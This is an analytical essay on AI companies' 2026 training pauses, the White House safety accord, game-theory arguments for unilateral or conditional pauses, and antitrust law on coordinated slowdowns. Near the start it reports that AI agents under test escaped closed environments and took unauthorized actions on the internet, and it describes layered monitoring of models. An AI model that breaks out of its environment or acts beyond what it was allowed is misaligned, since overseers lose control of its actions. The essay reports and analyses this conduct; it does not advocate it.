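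| **Late July:** OpenAI's first pause | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | Nobody with regular access | Anthropic said it needed no pause |
| **September 12:** endorsements of a slower pace | Nothing directly | No period given | Anyone could read them | Three leaders agreed with the first within nine hours |
| **September 25:** OpenAI announces a second pause | Training and use of its most capable models | Until it had fixed and tested its systems | Nobody with regular access | No rival announced a matching pause that month |
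| **September 28:** OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a new model | No date given | Customers | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 |
| **September 29:** White House accord | Nothing on pace | No end date | Outside auditors, for safety controls only | Six companies signed together |
| **November 30:** Anthropic announces a training delay | An earlier start on its next model | At least six weeks | Probably METR's team at Anthropic | OpenAI proposed shared limits hours later |
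| **November 30:** Anthropic's waiting period | Early use of new models in capabilities research | 14 days per model | Only someone with access to its records | OpenAI's proposal that day concerned capability limits |

### The July statement and OpenAI's first pause

The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government for help but did not promise to slow down themselves. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Leaders who want a joint slowdown but doubt that others do may see from such a list that some of them do. But the comments were personal, and one OpenAI researcher wrote that "no individual actor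 is willing to stop unilaterally".

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, both times after AI agents it was testing got out of closed environments and took unauthorized actions on the internet. In late July it halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, another unreleased model, which had not been involved in the July incident. It had reached this conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

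OpenAI's framework required it to slow development of models like Astra until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official confirmed that the company had voluntarily told the government about the delay. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development for safety reasons. A promise made without reference to competitors can therefore have some effect, at least when the company admits that the promise applies.

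OpenAI announced the two-week pause only on August 18, after it had ended, so competitors could not have responded while it lasted. OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it ran smaller tests, and competitors could have responded to that. Many Astra workloads were also on hold until security was stronger. But OpenAI did not say how long it would delay the large run, and no outside assessor yet had regular access to its training.

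Anthropic did not follow. On August 14 it had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Both companies were releasing some models first to selected partners, but Axios wrote that "neither is stopping". OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra within five weeks of its August 7 warning. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of the model had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan by September 11.

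### September: endorsements, a second pause and the accord

Siddiqui also relays a Bloomberg report that Altman had used a staff meeting to raise the idea of a voluntary pause with rival labs. The next morning, September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed in the early afternoon, and Hassabis wrote that evening that the direction was correct but that "the details need working through". Berkowitz said the companies still had to agree on what "slow" meant.

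They had endorsed something rather modest. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and the only step Anthropic took alone that day was to commit to embedded evaluators. He expected some forms of coordination to need the government's help for legal reasons, and chatbot subscribers soon sued the companies over an alleged agreement to slow down. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work. This was a real sacrifice, but OpenAI could still raise money privately, and by the end of the month it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion.

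None of the four had named a limit that the others could copy or catch them breaking. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared international standards and listed an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. This was consistent with OpenAI's earlier endorsement because the company had not endorsed any particular speed.

OpenAI paused training a second time after another agent got onto the internet on September 20, despite the improvements made in August. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, quotes Micah Carroll, one of OpenAI's safety leads, as saying that all inference with its most capable models would remain paused until the company had strengthened its systems further. Inference means running a model, and reinforcement learning depends on it. OpenAI said it would resume training after it had confirmed that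 the gap was closed and tested the system again.

On September 28 OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the new version was more persistent in completing tasks, but that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorized behaviour. Rivals could at least see that the model was not on sale.

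The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed a day later. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, as did Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- monitoring of a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
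- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board that receives all their reports

The accord creates no legal requirements and doesn't limit how fast companies train AI models. President Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei called it "a start". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could use those meetings to work out limits later.

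At its developer conference the same day, OpenAI presented a new personal assistant and other products meant to make AI more persistent and independent (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Despite its pause, OpenAI was still using its existing models to compete.

### Anthropic's steps in November

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company needed the time mainly to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment. He described the delay as a precaution, not a response to a security incident, and said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but Lifland estimates that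 the delay would set back AI progress by only two or three days. Both can be right, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits, and six weeks may still matter to sales.

Amodei announced the 14-day waiting period in the same essay. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic also planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work and to replace some outside software with its own to make its weights harder to steal. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, so the pause had not yet hurt it much.

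OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards at each new threshold. Deutscher writes that OpenAI had taken a similar step to Anthropic's with its next flagship model, which sounds like a matching delay. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, takes Altman to mean the September pause. Landymore's reading seems more likely, because *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes OpenAI as describing a past decision to pause training and evaluation. If that reading is right, OpenAI cited an earlier pause as evidence of good faith and did not commit to a new one.

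OpenAI and Google both kept releasing better models. By early December OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version than the one it had held back in September, and Google was selling Gemini 4. Anthropic's unreleased models also kept improving, and the best were stronger than Fable 5.2. Anthropic may have held them back out of restraint, but companies normally take time to test and prepare a model before selling it, and a competitor could not tell from outside whether a delay was restraint or routine preparation.

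### Did one company's restraint cause another's?

OpenAI's two pauses do not look reciprocal. The company began both while its competitors were still training, and it made ending them depend on its own security work. In its August announcement, it gave no reason involving a competitor.

Anthropic's November delay is a less clear case. Amodei's stated reasons concerned his own company's security and alignment, and he did not say that Anthropic would resume early if others kept training. But he presented its voluntary steps as a demonstration of the rules he wanted for everyone. OpenAI's pauses may also have meant that Anthropic had less to lose from a six-week delay, though none of his reported remarks suggest that this influenced him.

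Anthropic's position had changed considerably since August, when it said it needed no pause. In September Amodei explained that AI progress had accelerated and that OpenAI's July incident had alarmed him. He thought every developer should "act as if" it had happened to them. OpenAI therefore influenced Anthropic, but Amodei cited OpenAI's incident rather than its pause. Several companies can slow down because the same event alarmed them, without any of them responding to another's restraint.

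Embedded evaluators are the best evidence that one company's example can change another's behaviour. Anthropic committed to them on September 12, Altman promised similar access that month, and OpenAI began a narrower programme in November. Amodei calls this sort of influence a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

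That mechanism works through competition for staff, so it needs no threats or promises between rivals. It could spread practices that researchers like and companies can easily adopt, but a company might lose more from a long training delay than it would gain from a few recruits. The main evidence for it is Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, which could give other companies a false impression of how much recruits care.

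Employees may have influenced OpenAI more directly. Several of its safety leaders had left by August, and Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, OpenAI had a reason to pause even if no competitor held back.

So far, the companies have responded to each other's statements within hours, but there is little evidence that any of them has made a sacrifice in response to another's. Five months is a short time to judge by. A company might also hide that it slowed down because a competitor did, since admitting this could help the plaintiffs in an antitrust case.

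### Publicity and regulatory capture

Some critics doubt that these steps are restraint at all. In September, Sacks suspected that the motive was regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to control it, and added that the calls for pacing might be "an election-season psyop". Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but expects him to revise his proposals whenever they get in Anthropic's way. He argues that Anthropic consistently asks for regulation that favours it, because the rules would require competitors to adopt practices Anthropic already has. He also compares evaluators without government backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

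Anthropic's February retreat supports Karpf's prediction. OpenAI's record is also open to criticism. During OpenAI's September conference, The New York Times reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began attacking outside systems. If the company had acted on those warnings, it might have needed less of a pause later.

The capture theory fits other facts less well. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and he opposes using regulation to weaken companies' liability for harm. A company that only wanted convenient rules would probably prefer a single federal law that protected it from stricter state laws and from liability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some Anthropic investors wanted him to talk less about disaster, although another found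 his warnings credible.

A company that sincerely wanted to slow down but could not trust its competitors to follow would also ask the government to bind them, so the request is weak evidence for either of the two motives. What a company gives up before any law exists is better evidence, and Sacks had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for one. Anthropic's six weeks partly meet that challenge, though outsiders cannot yet estimate well how much the company gave up.

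Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety, but considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He argues that when Anthropic leads the race in order to set a good example, it also encourages its competitors to race.

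## How restraint could begin: going first, conditional offers and agreements

The armies that refrained from using gas in the Second World War did so from the start, but AI developers are already racing, so at least one of them would have to slow down while its rivals were still going at full speed. It could go first and hope the others follow, or it could slow down on the condition that they do. Several companies could also agree to slow down together, which would reduce the danger of falling behind but might be illegal in the United States.

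### Osgood's proposal for going first

The American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a method for going first in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), which he called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. A government announces a small concession and its date, explains that it is part of a deliberate policy, and invites the rival to reply with a step of its own choosing. It makes the concession on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. If the rival does nothing, the government makes a few more small concessions before giving up. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. Throughout, the government keeps enough weapons to defend itself.

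Tit for tat can't end a race that has already started, because each side keeps copying the other's last move. Under GRIT, one side makes several cooperative moves in a row without waiting for a reply, which can end the race.

A first step reassures a rival more when fewer insincere developers would take it. In the assurance game, a side does better to hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Suppose a developer sees a 40% chance that a competitor sincerely wants joint restraint, and that all sincere competitors would take a certain first step, along with two thirds of insincere ones. Seeing the step raises the developer's estimate to 50%, which is just enough. The step therefore has to demand enough sacrifice to put off at least a third of insincere competitors. If falling behind would be a disaster (S = −3), the estimate has to reach 80%, and the step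 has to put off five sixths of them. A statement that requires no sacrifice puts off nobody, so the September endorsements of a slower pace can't have reassured a doubtful competitor much.

### What happened when governments went first

On June 10, 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, traces what followed. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet government stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts. Five days after the speech, Khrushchev welcomed it and said he had halted production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline that month and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August.

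Neither side gave up much in the early steps. The United States had finished a long series of atmospheric tests the previous November, and Etzioni thought the Soviet bombers were probably due for retirement anyway. Both governments had also come close to nuclear war over Cuba eight months earlier and had good reason to improve relations. The events followed Osgood's sequence closely, but they might have happened without Kennedy's speech.

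Mikhail Gorbachev gave up more in 1985, when he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests from August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him. He extended the halt several times and let American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The Reagan administration replied that the Soviet Union had just completed a burst of testing and that the United States still needed to test. The United States carried out more than twenty tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

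Gorbachev declared another halt in October 1991, in his speech answering Bush's withdrawal of tactical weapons. This time the US Congress imposed an American moratorium within a year, and the United States has not conducted a full nuclear test since. The offer was much the same both times, but by 1991 the Cold War was ending and many in Washington wanted to stop testing anyway. Going first seems to work mainly when the rival would like to hold back but doubts that the other side will.

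Laboratory games, in which experimenters can vary one rule at a time, provide somewhat better evidence. The psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed these experiments in 1978 and found that they generally supported Osgood, including his advice to announce each step and carry it out as promised. But the players risked very little and could usually see at once whether the other side had kept its word.

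Anthropic's steps in November resemble GRIT in that they were limited, public and taken without a promise from anyone else. But Osgood wanted steps that the rival could check, and competitors cannot see whether Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model in its research. Osgood also wanted steps to be announced in advance, and OpenAI announced its two-week pause in the summer only after it had ended.

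### The argument over stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026, AI safety researchers and commentators argued about a much larger first step. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026), a psychiatrist whose blog many AI safety researchers read, criticized the view that the only ethical course is to "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As he describes it, the view holds that companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if their competitors don't, that their employees should quit, including those who work on safety, and that countries should restrict AI even if others keep racing.

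Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A and hopes would last decades. His case against stopping alone starts from the premise that Plan A may fail. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees with much of Alexander's essay but accepts this premise and considers it his best point.

If there is no global pause, Alexander's fallback is Plan C, in which the leading companies that care about safety pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts. Two such companies with a two-month lead, for example, would spend those months on alignment research (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), with help from models on the brink of superintelligence. They would then release their own system just before the others caught up. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race continues.

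Alexander therefore argues that a careful company should not stop by itself, because it would give up the lead that Plan C needs for a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause, or none. Mowshowitz doubts this. He agrees that extreme forms of stopping alone could damage Plan C, but thinks that many of the actions Alexander criticizes would help both plans. On balance, he expects the reasonable ones to help even Plan C, though he isn't sure.

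They also disagree about whether resignations work. Mowshowitz thinks they obviously do when the person leaving raises the alarm. The September endorsements fit his view, since they came shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, but an OpenAI incident had also alarmed Amodei by then.

Whether stopping alone does any good depends on how much it reduces the danger. In the earlier example, if any company raced, there was a 10% chance of a disaster in which every developer would lose 30 points. A company got −3 if it stopped alone and −2 if it raced alongside its rival. Suppose instead that one racing company is less dangerous than two, perhaps because it hurries less. If stopping alone lowers the chance of disaster below about 6.7%, a company does better to stop even if its rival continues. But at that level of danger, the rival also gets more from racing alone than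 from joint restraint, so it has no reason to follow. Stopping alone could then make everyone safer without leading to mutual restraint.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He applies a rule he learned from Alexander's older essays, which is to act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. He argues that Plan C fails this test because anyone who thinks they are the good side can use it to justify racing ahead. He considers it much gentler in tone than nationalist calls to win the AI race, but writes that in practice the two "amount to basically the exact same thing". Felstead, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), describes the same problem among companies, each of which may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going.

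Alexander replied that he also wants a bargain that benefits everyone, and accepted that the careful companies might fail to reach one. But he denied that the better side should surrender if they did. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting, or any country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this reply and answers it with other analogies. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

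The nuclear analogy depends on the weapon being safe in its owner's hands. A stored warhead can deter an enemy without exploding, but a superintelligent system that escaped its developer's control would endanger the developer too. So the nuclear analogy fits if a careful company could probably control what it builds. Otherwise, Pace's fits better. Arguments about rivalry can't settle this disagreement because it is about alignment research.

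Plan C also has the leading companies wait to pause until just before superintelligence, when restraint is hardest to keep because a single breach might decide the race. If they have never kept a smaller limit together, they will have little reason to trust each other to keep this one. So even someone who accepts Alexander's argument against stopping alone has reason to want some mutual restraint much earlier.

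### A pause that ends if nobody follows

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of going first. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition, and offers to adapt that definition with others later. Its researchers move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs. If others do not pause in response, the company resumes training.

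In June, Anthropic promised to pause once its competitors verifiably had. If every company promised only that, all of them could wait for someone else to start. Irving's company has already stopped, so its rivals have something to respond to. Lifland similarly proposes that the United States pause first to show China that it is serious, then resume as slowly as it safely can if negotiations fail. Amodei rejects pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable".

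A company risks much less by going first if it sets a time limit. With the payoffs used earlier (R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and δ = 0.9), a company that holds back alone loses 1 point per period compared with racing. Over three periods, it loses 2.71 points at present value, and it gains 14.58 if its rivals then join it for good. The pause is worthwhile if the chance that they follow is at least 19%. A company that would stay paused forever needs a chance of about 46%, because it loses 10 points if nobody follows. If S is −3, these thresholds rise to 74% and 91%. The calculations assume that the company can rejoin the race on equal terms, so they understate the loss if a small lead tends to grow.

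Rivals can also wait for the pause to end, collecting the temptation payoff T for as long as it lasts, as the Soviet Union did while the United States was getting ready to test again. If T is 5, they do better to follow only if the company will wait no more than six periods; if T is 13, the limit is one period. A longer pause gives the company more time to find out what its rivals are doing, but it also gives them more reason not to follow.

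### What would count as following?

Irving argues that a conditional pause is no easier to obtain than an open-ended one, even though it seems to ask for less, because the company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about why its rivals are behaving as they are. He observes that companies don't usually act on such evidence.

Suppose a company announces on January 1 that it has stopped frontier training and will resume on April 1 unless its main competitors have stopped too. By March 31 it might have learned the following about five of them:

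| What the company has learned | Why the competitor may have followed | Why it may not have |
|---|---|---|
| **A** has released nothing since January | It may have stopped training | It may be between releases |
| **B** released a stronger model in February | It may have finished training in December | It may have trained the model throughout January |
| **C** says it has stopped pretraining | It has given up something specific | It is still improving existing models with reinforcement learning |
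| **D** paused after a security incident | It isn't training now | It will resume once it has fixed the problem, whatever anyone else does |
| **E** says it supports a slower pace | It may be preparing to stop | It hasn't changed anything yet |

Even a fairly simple case leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose the company initially put the chance that A would follow at 30%, and that a developer at full speed goes three months without a release 30% of the time. Three months without a release from A then raises the estimate only to 59%. Managers who want to resume will emphasize B and D, while safety researchers will probably point to A and C.

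Deciding when to end an open-ended pause also takes judgement, but mostly about the company's own models and security, which its staff know how to test. OpenAI ended its summer pause on such grounds. Irving is therefore probably right that a conditional pause is harder to carry out. A board may still be more willing to approve one, because the directors can see in advance how much they might lose.

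The company could make the decision easier by publishing a test beforehand that leaves little to interpret. For example, it might resume unless three of four named competitors had announced a stop to new pretraining runs and an evaluator inside each had confirmed it. But the company cannot put evaluators inside its competitors or make them use its definition of a pretraining run, so a good test needs their cooperation.

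A shared trigger would avoid the question of who followed whom. Under the common limit on pretraining loss that OpenAI's Pachocki proposed in November, each company would check its own loss instead of guessing at its rivals' motives. But a company far from the limit would give up nothing at first.

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, suggest that a developer pause certain work if its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would be told and would pause related work too, and all would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. A company would have to report its most alarming result, which would also pause its competitors' work. A trailing company might welcome the power to do that, though a leading one might fear it.

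Neither trigger exists yet, but a company could begin a conditional pause now. A pause with a deadline would meet Sacks's challenge to slow down without waiting for the government, and it would not commit the company to losing the race. It would also be legally safer than an agreement, as long as the company actually acted alone.

### How antitrust law separates parallel conduct from agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade, but it does not forbid competitors from acting alike without an agreement. Two airlines probably violate the Act if they agree to cut flights, but they break no law if each cuts flights because it expects the other to.

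Companies rarely write such agreements down, so courts often have to infer them. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers accused the big regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. They pointed out that none had entered another's territory, although it might have been profitable, and quoted the head of one company, who had said that doing so might bring quick money but would not be right. The Supreme Court threw the case out because each company might have stayed out for its own reasons. It held that for a lawsuit to go ahead, plaintiffs must allege facts beyond parallel conduct that suggest an agreement.

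Lawyers call such facts "plus factors". They include private contacts between the companies, and conduct that would have hurt each company unless the others did the same. An open invitation can count too. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager sent eight film distributors the same letter, with all their names on it, asking for restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely complied. There was no direct evidence that they had spoken to one another, but the Supreme Court held that they had formed a conspiracy because each knew that the plan depended on all of them.

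These tests fit tacit restraint awkwardly. A developer practises it only if it would go ahead once its rivals did, and courts look for almost the same thing when deciding whether companies have an agreement. But the Supreme Court said in *Brooke Group* (1993) that tacit coordination among a few large companies, without an agreement, is "not in itself unlawful".

If a court did find an agreement to pause, the companies might not get a chance to justify it. Felstead explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but condemn a few kinds automatically (*per se*). Agreements to limit output are the standard example, and a joint pause in developing products closely resembles one. Safety may not be a defense either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because the Sherman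 Act is based on the assumption that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but that few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

| Form of pause | What connects the companies | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Only public pressure | Little |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | The auditor | Easier to defend than a pact, but still resembles a joint restraint |
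| The companies sign a pact | Their promises to one another | High, with possible *per se* illegality |
| A law requires all of them to stop | The government | Largely gone |

Firm commitments, notices to competitors, verification and penalties make a pause reliable, but they are also the best proof that an agreement exists. The arrangement with the least legal risk therefore gives each company the least assurance that the others will keep to the pause.

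### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so made subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the coordination began with the employees' statement in July and mostly took place on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and the other three leaders endorsed it.

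The plaintiffs object to companies replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their position is close to Sacks's challenge, since both would leave each company to slow down alone.

The press had reported no ruling in the case by early December. The plaintiffs have one advantage over those in *Twombly*, who had to infer an agreement mainly from silence and inaction. Here the rivals' leaders publicly said within hours that they agreed with a proposal for joint action. Amodei's essay also reached all of them at once, rather like the cinema manager's letter.

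However, the leaders agreed with an essay without agreeing to act, and they named no speed, date or limit. Much of the essay asked for government action, and American law generally protects companies that lobby together. All four could also cite safety as an independent reason to slow down. The plaintiffs would also need to show harm, which will be difficult while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep releasing stronger models. The case looks weak on the events of September alone, but matching pauses would strengthen it, especially if the companies had discussed them privately.

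### Waivers, exemptions and guidance

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government to mediate discussions between the companies "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes Altman as welcoming federal safety requirements but seeing no need to wait for an exemption or new law before starting work. The two positions are compatible if Altman meant work OpenAI could do alone, such as admitting evaluators, but they conflict if that work included setting a common pace.

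A waiver from the administration might not protect the companies much. Federal officials could promise not to prosecute, but Felstead notes that state attorneys general would not be bound by that promise, and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their joint purchases of gasoline. The Supreme Court held that this approval gave them no immunity because Congress had not authorized it. For the same reason, the regular meetings planned under the White House accord are not automatically protected from antitrust claims.

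Some members of Congress have tried to ease antitrust limits on cooperation between AI developers. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported one attempt in September. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) described another bill in August, meant to keep antitrust law from discouraging legitimate work on AI security risks. Protecting an exchange of security information is much easier to justify than protecting an agreement to slow down, because the exchange does not directly reduce what customers can buy.

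The administration has shown little sympathy. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both more regulation and an exemption from antitrust law. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay, one that would cover a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse" and proposed its own structure for safety talks.

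Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, thinks the companies can do more joint safety work under existing law than the debate over a waiver implies. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* sets out four routes, each with a different degree of protection and oversight. Felstead is more worried that uncertainty about the law discourages such work. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of experts whether the law should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. One answer it offered was that no exemption is needed, because existing principles can recognize genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. The panel also considered whether regulators should give clearer guidance. Such guidance could come fairly soon. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026),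 the Justice Department and the FTC are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000.

Felstead wants the new guidelines to say when courts should weigh a pause on its merits instead of condemning it automatically. Guidelines do not bind courts, so they would reduce the risk of a lawsuit but not remove it. He thinks a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at certain thresholds would be the cleanest solution but is the least likely one in the near term.

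### Can a company signal restraint in public?

Tacit restraint depends on signals, because rivals who cannot negotiate need another way to learn each other's limits. American regulators have sometimes treated public signals as unlawful invitations to collude. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, told investors on a call that the company would stop pursuing its only rival's customers and raise its prices. He said it would resume the price war if the rival went after Valassis's customers. The FTC brought a case in 2006 without alleging that the rival had accepted the offer, and Valassis agreed not to make such offers again.

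Airlines have faced similar trouble over output. In 2015, passengers sued four of them, partly because their executives had repeatedly praised "capacity discipline", meaning restraint in adding flights, to investors. A court let the case proceed the next year, and American and Southwest later settled for a total of $60 million without admitting wrongdoing. But in a separate case in 2018, an appeals court found that public remarks by Delta and AirTran executives did not prove that the airlines had agreed on baggage fees. Public signals therefore create some legal risk, which depends on what executives say and what other evidence plaintiffs can find.

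AI developers have a better justification for speaking publicly than Valassis did, because customers, employees and governments all have reason to want to know that a company has found a model too dangerous to train or sell. An announcement that gives the company's own reasons, like OpenAI's in August, carries little legal risk even if competitors are listening. Telling competitors that a pause will continue only if they pause too is riskier, and arranging a pause with them in private is the riskiest.

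Osgood's method thus carries less legal risk than Irving's. Osgood wanted each step to go ahead whether or not the rival had promised anything, as it would if a company were acting independently. His invitation to reciprocate is the risky part. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to announce its pause and the reasons for it, but leave out what it expects from its competitors. The competitors would then not know that they could keep the pause going by pausing too.
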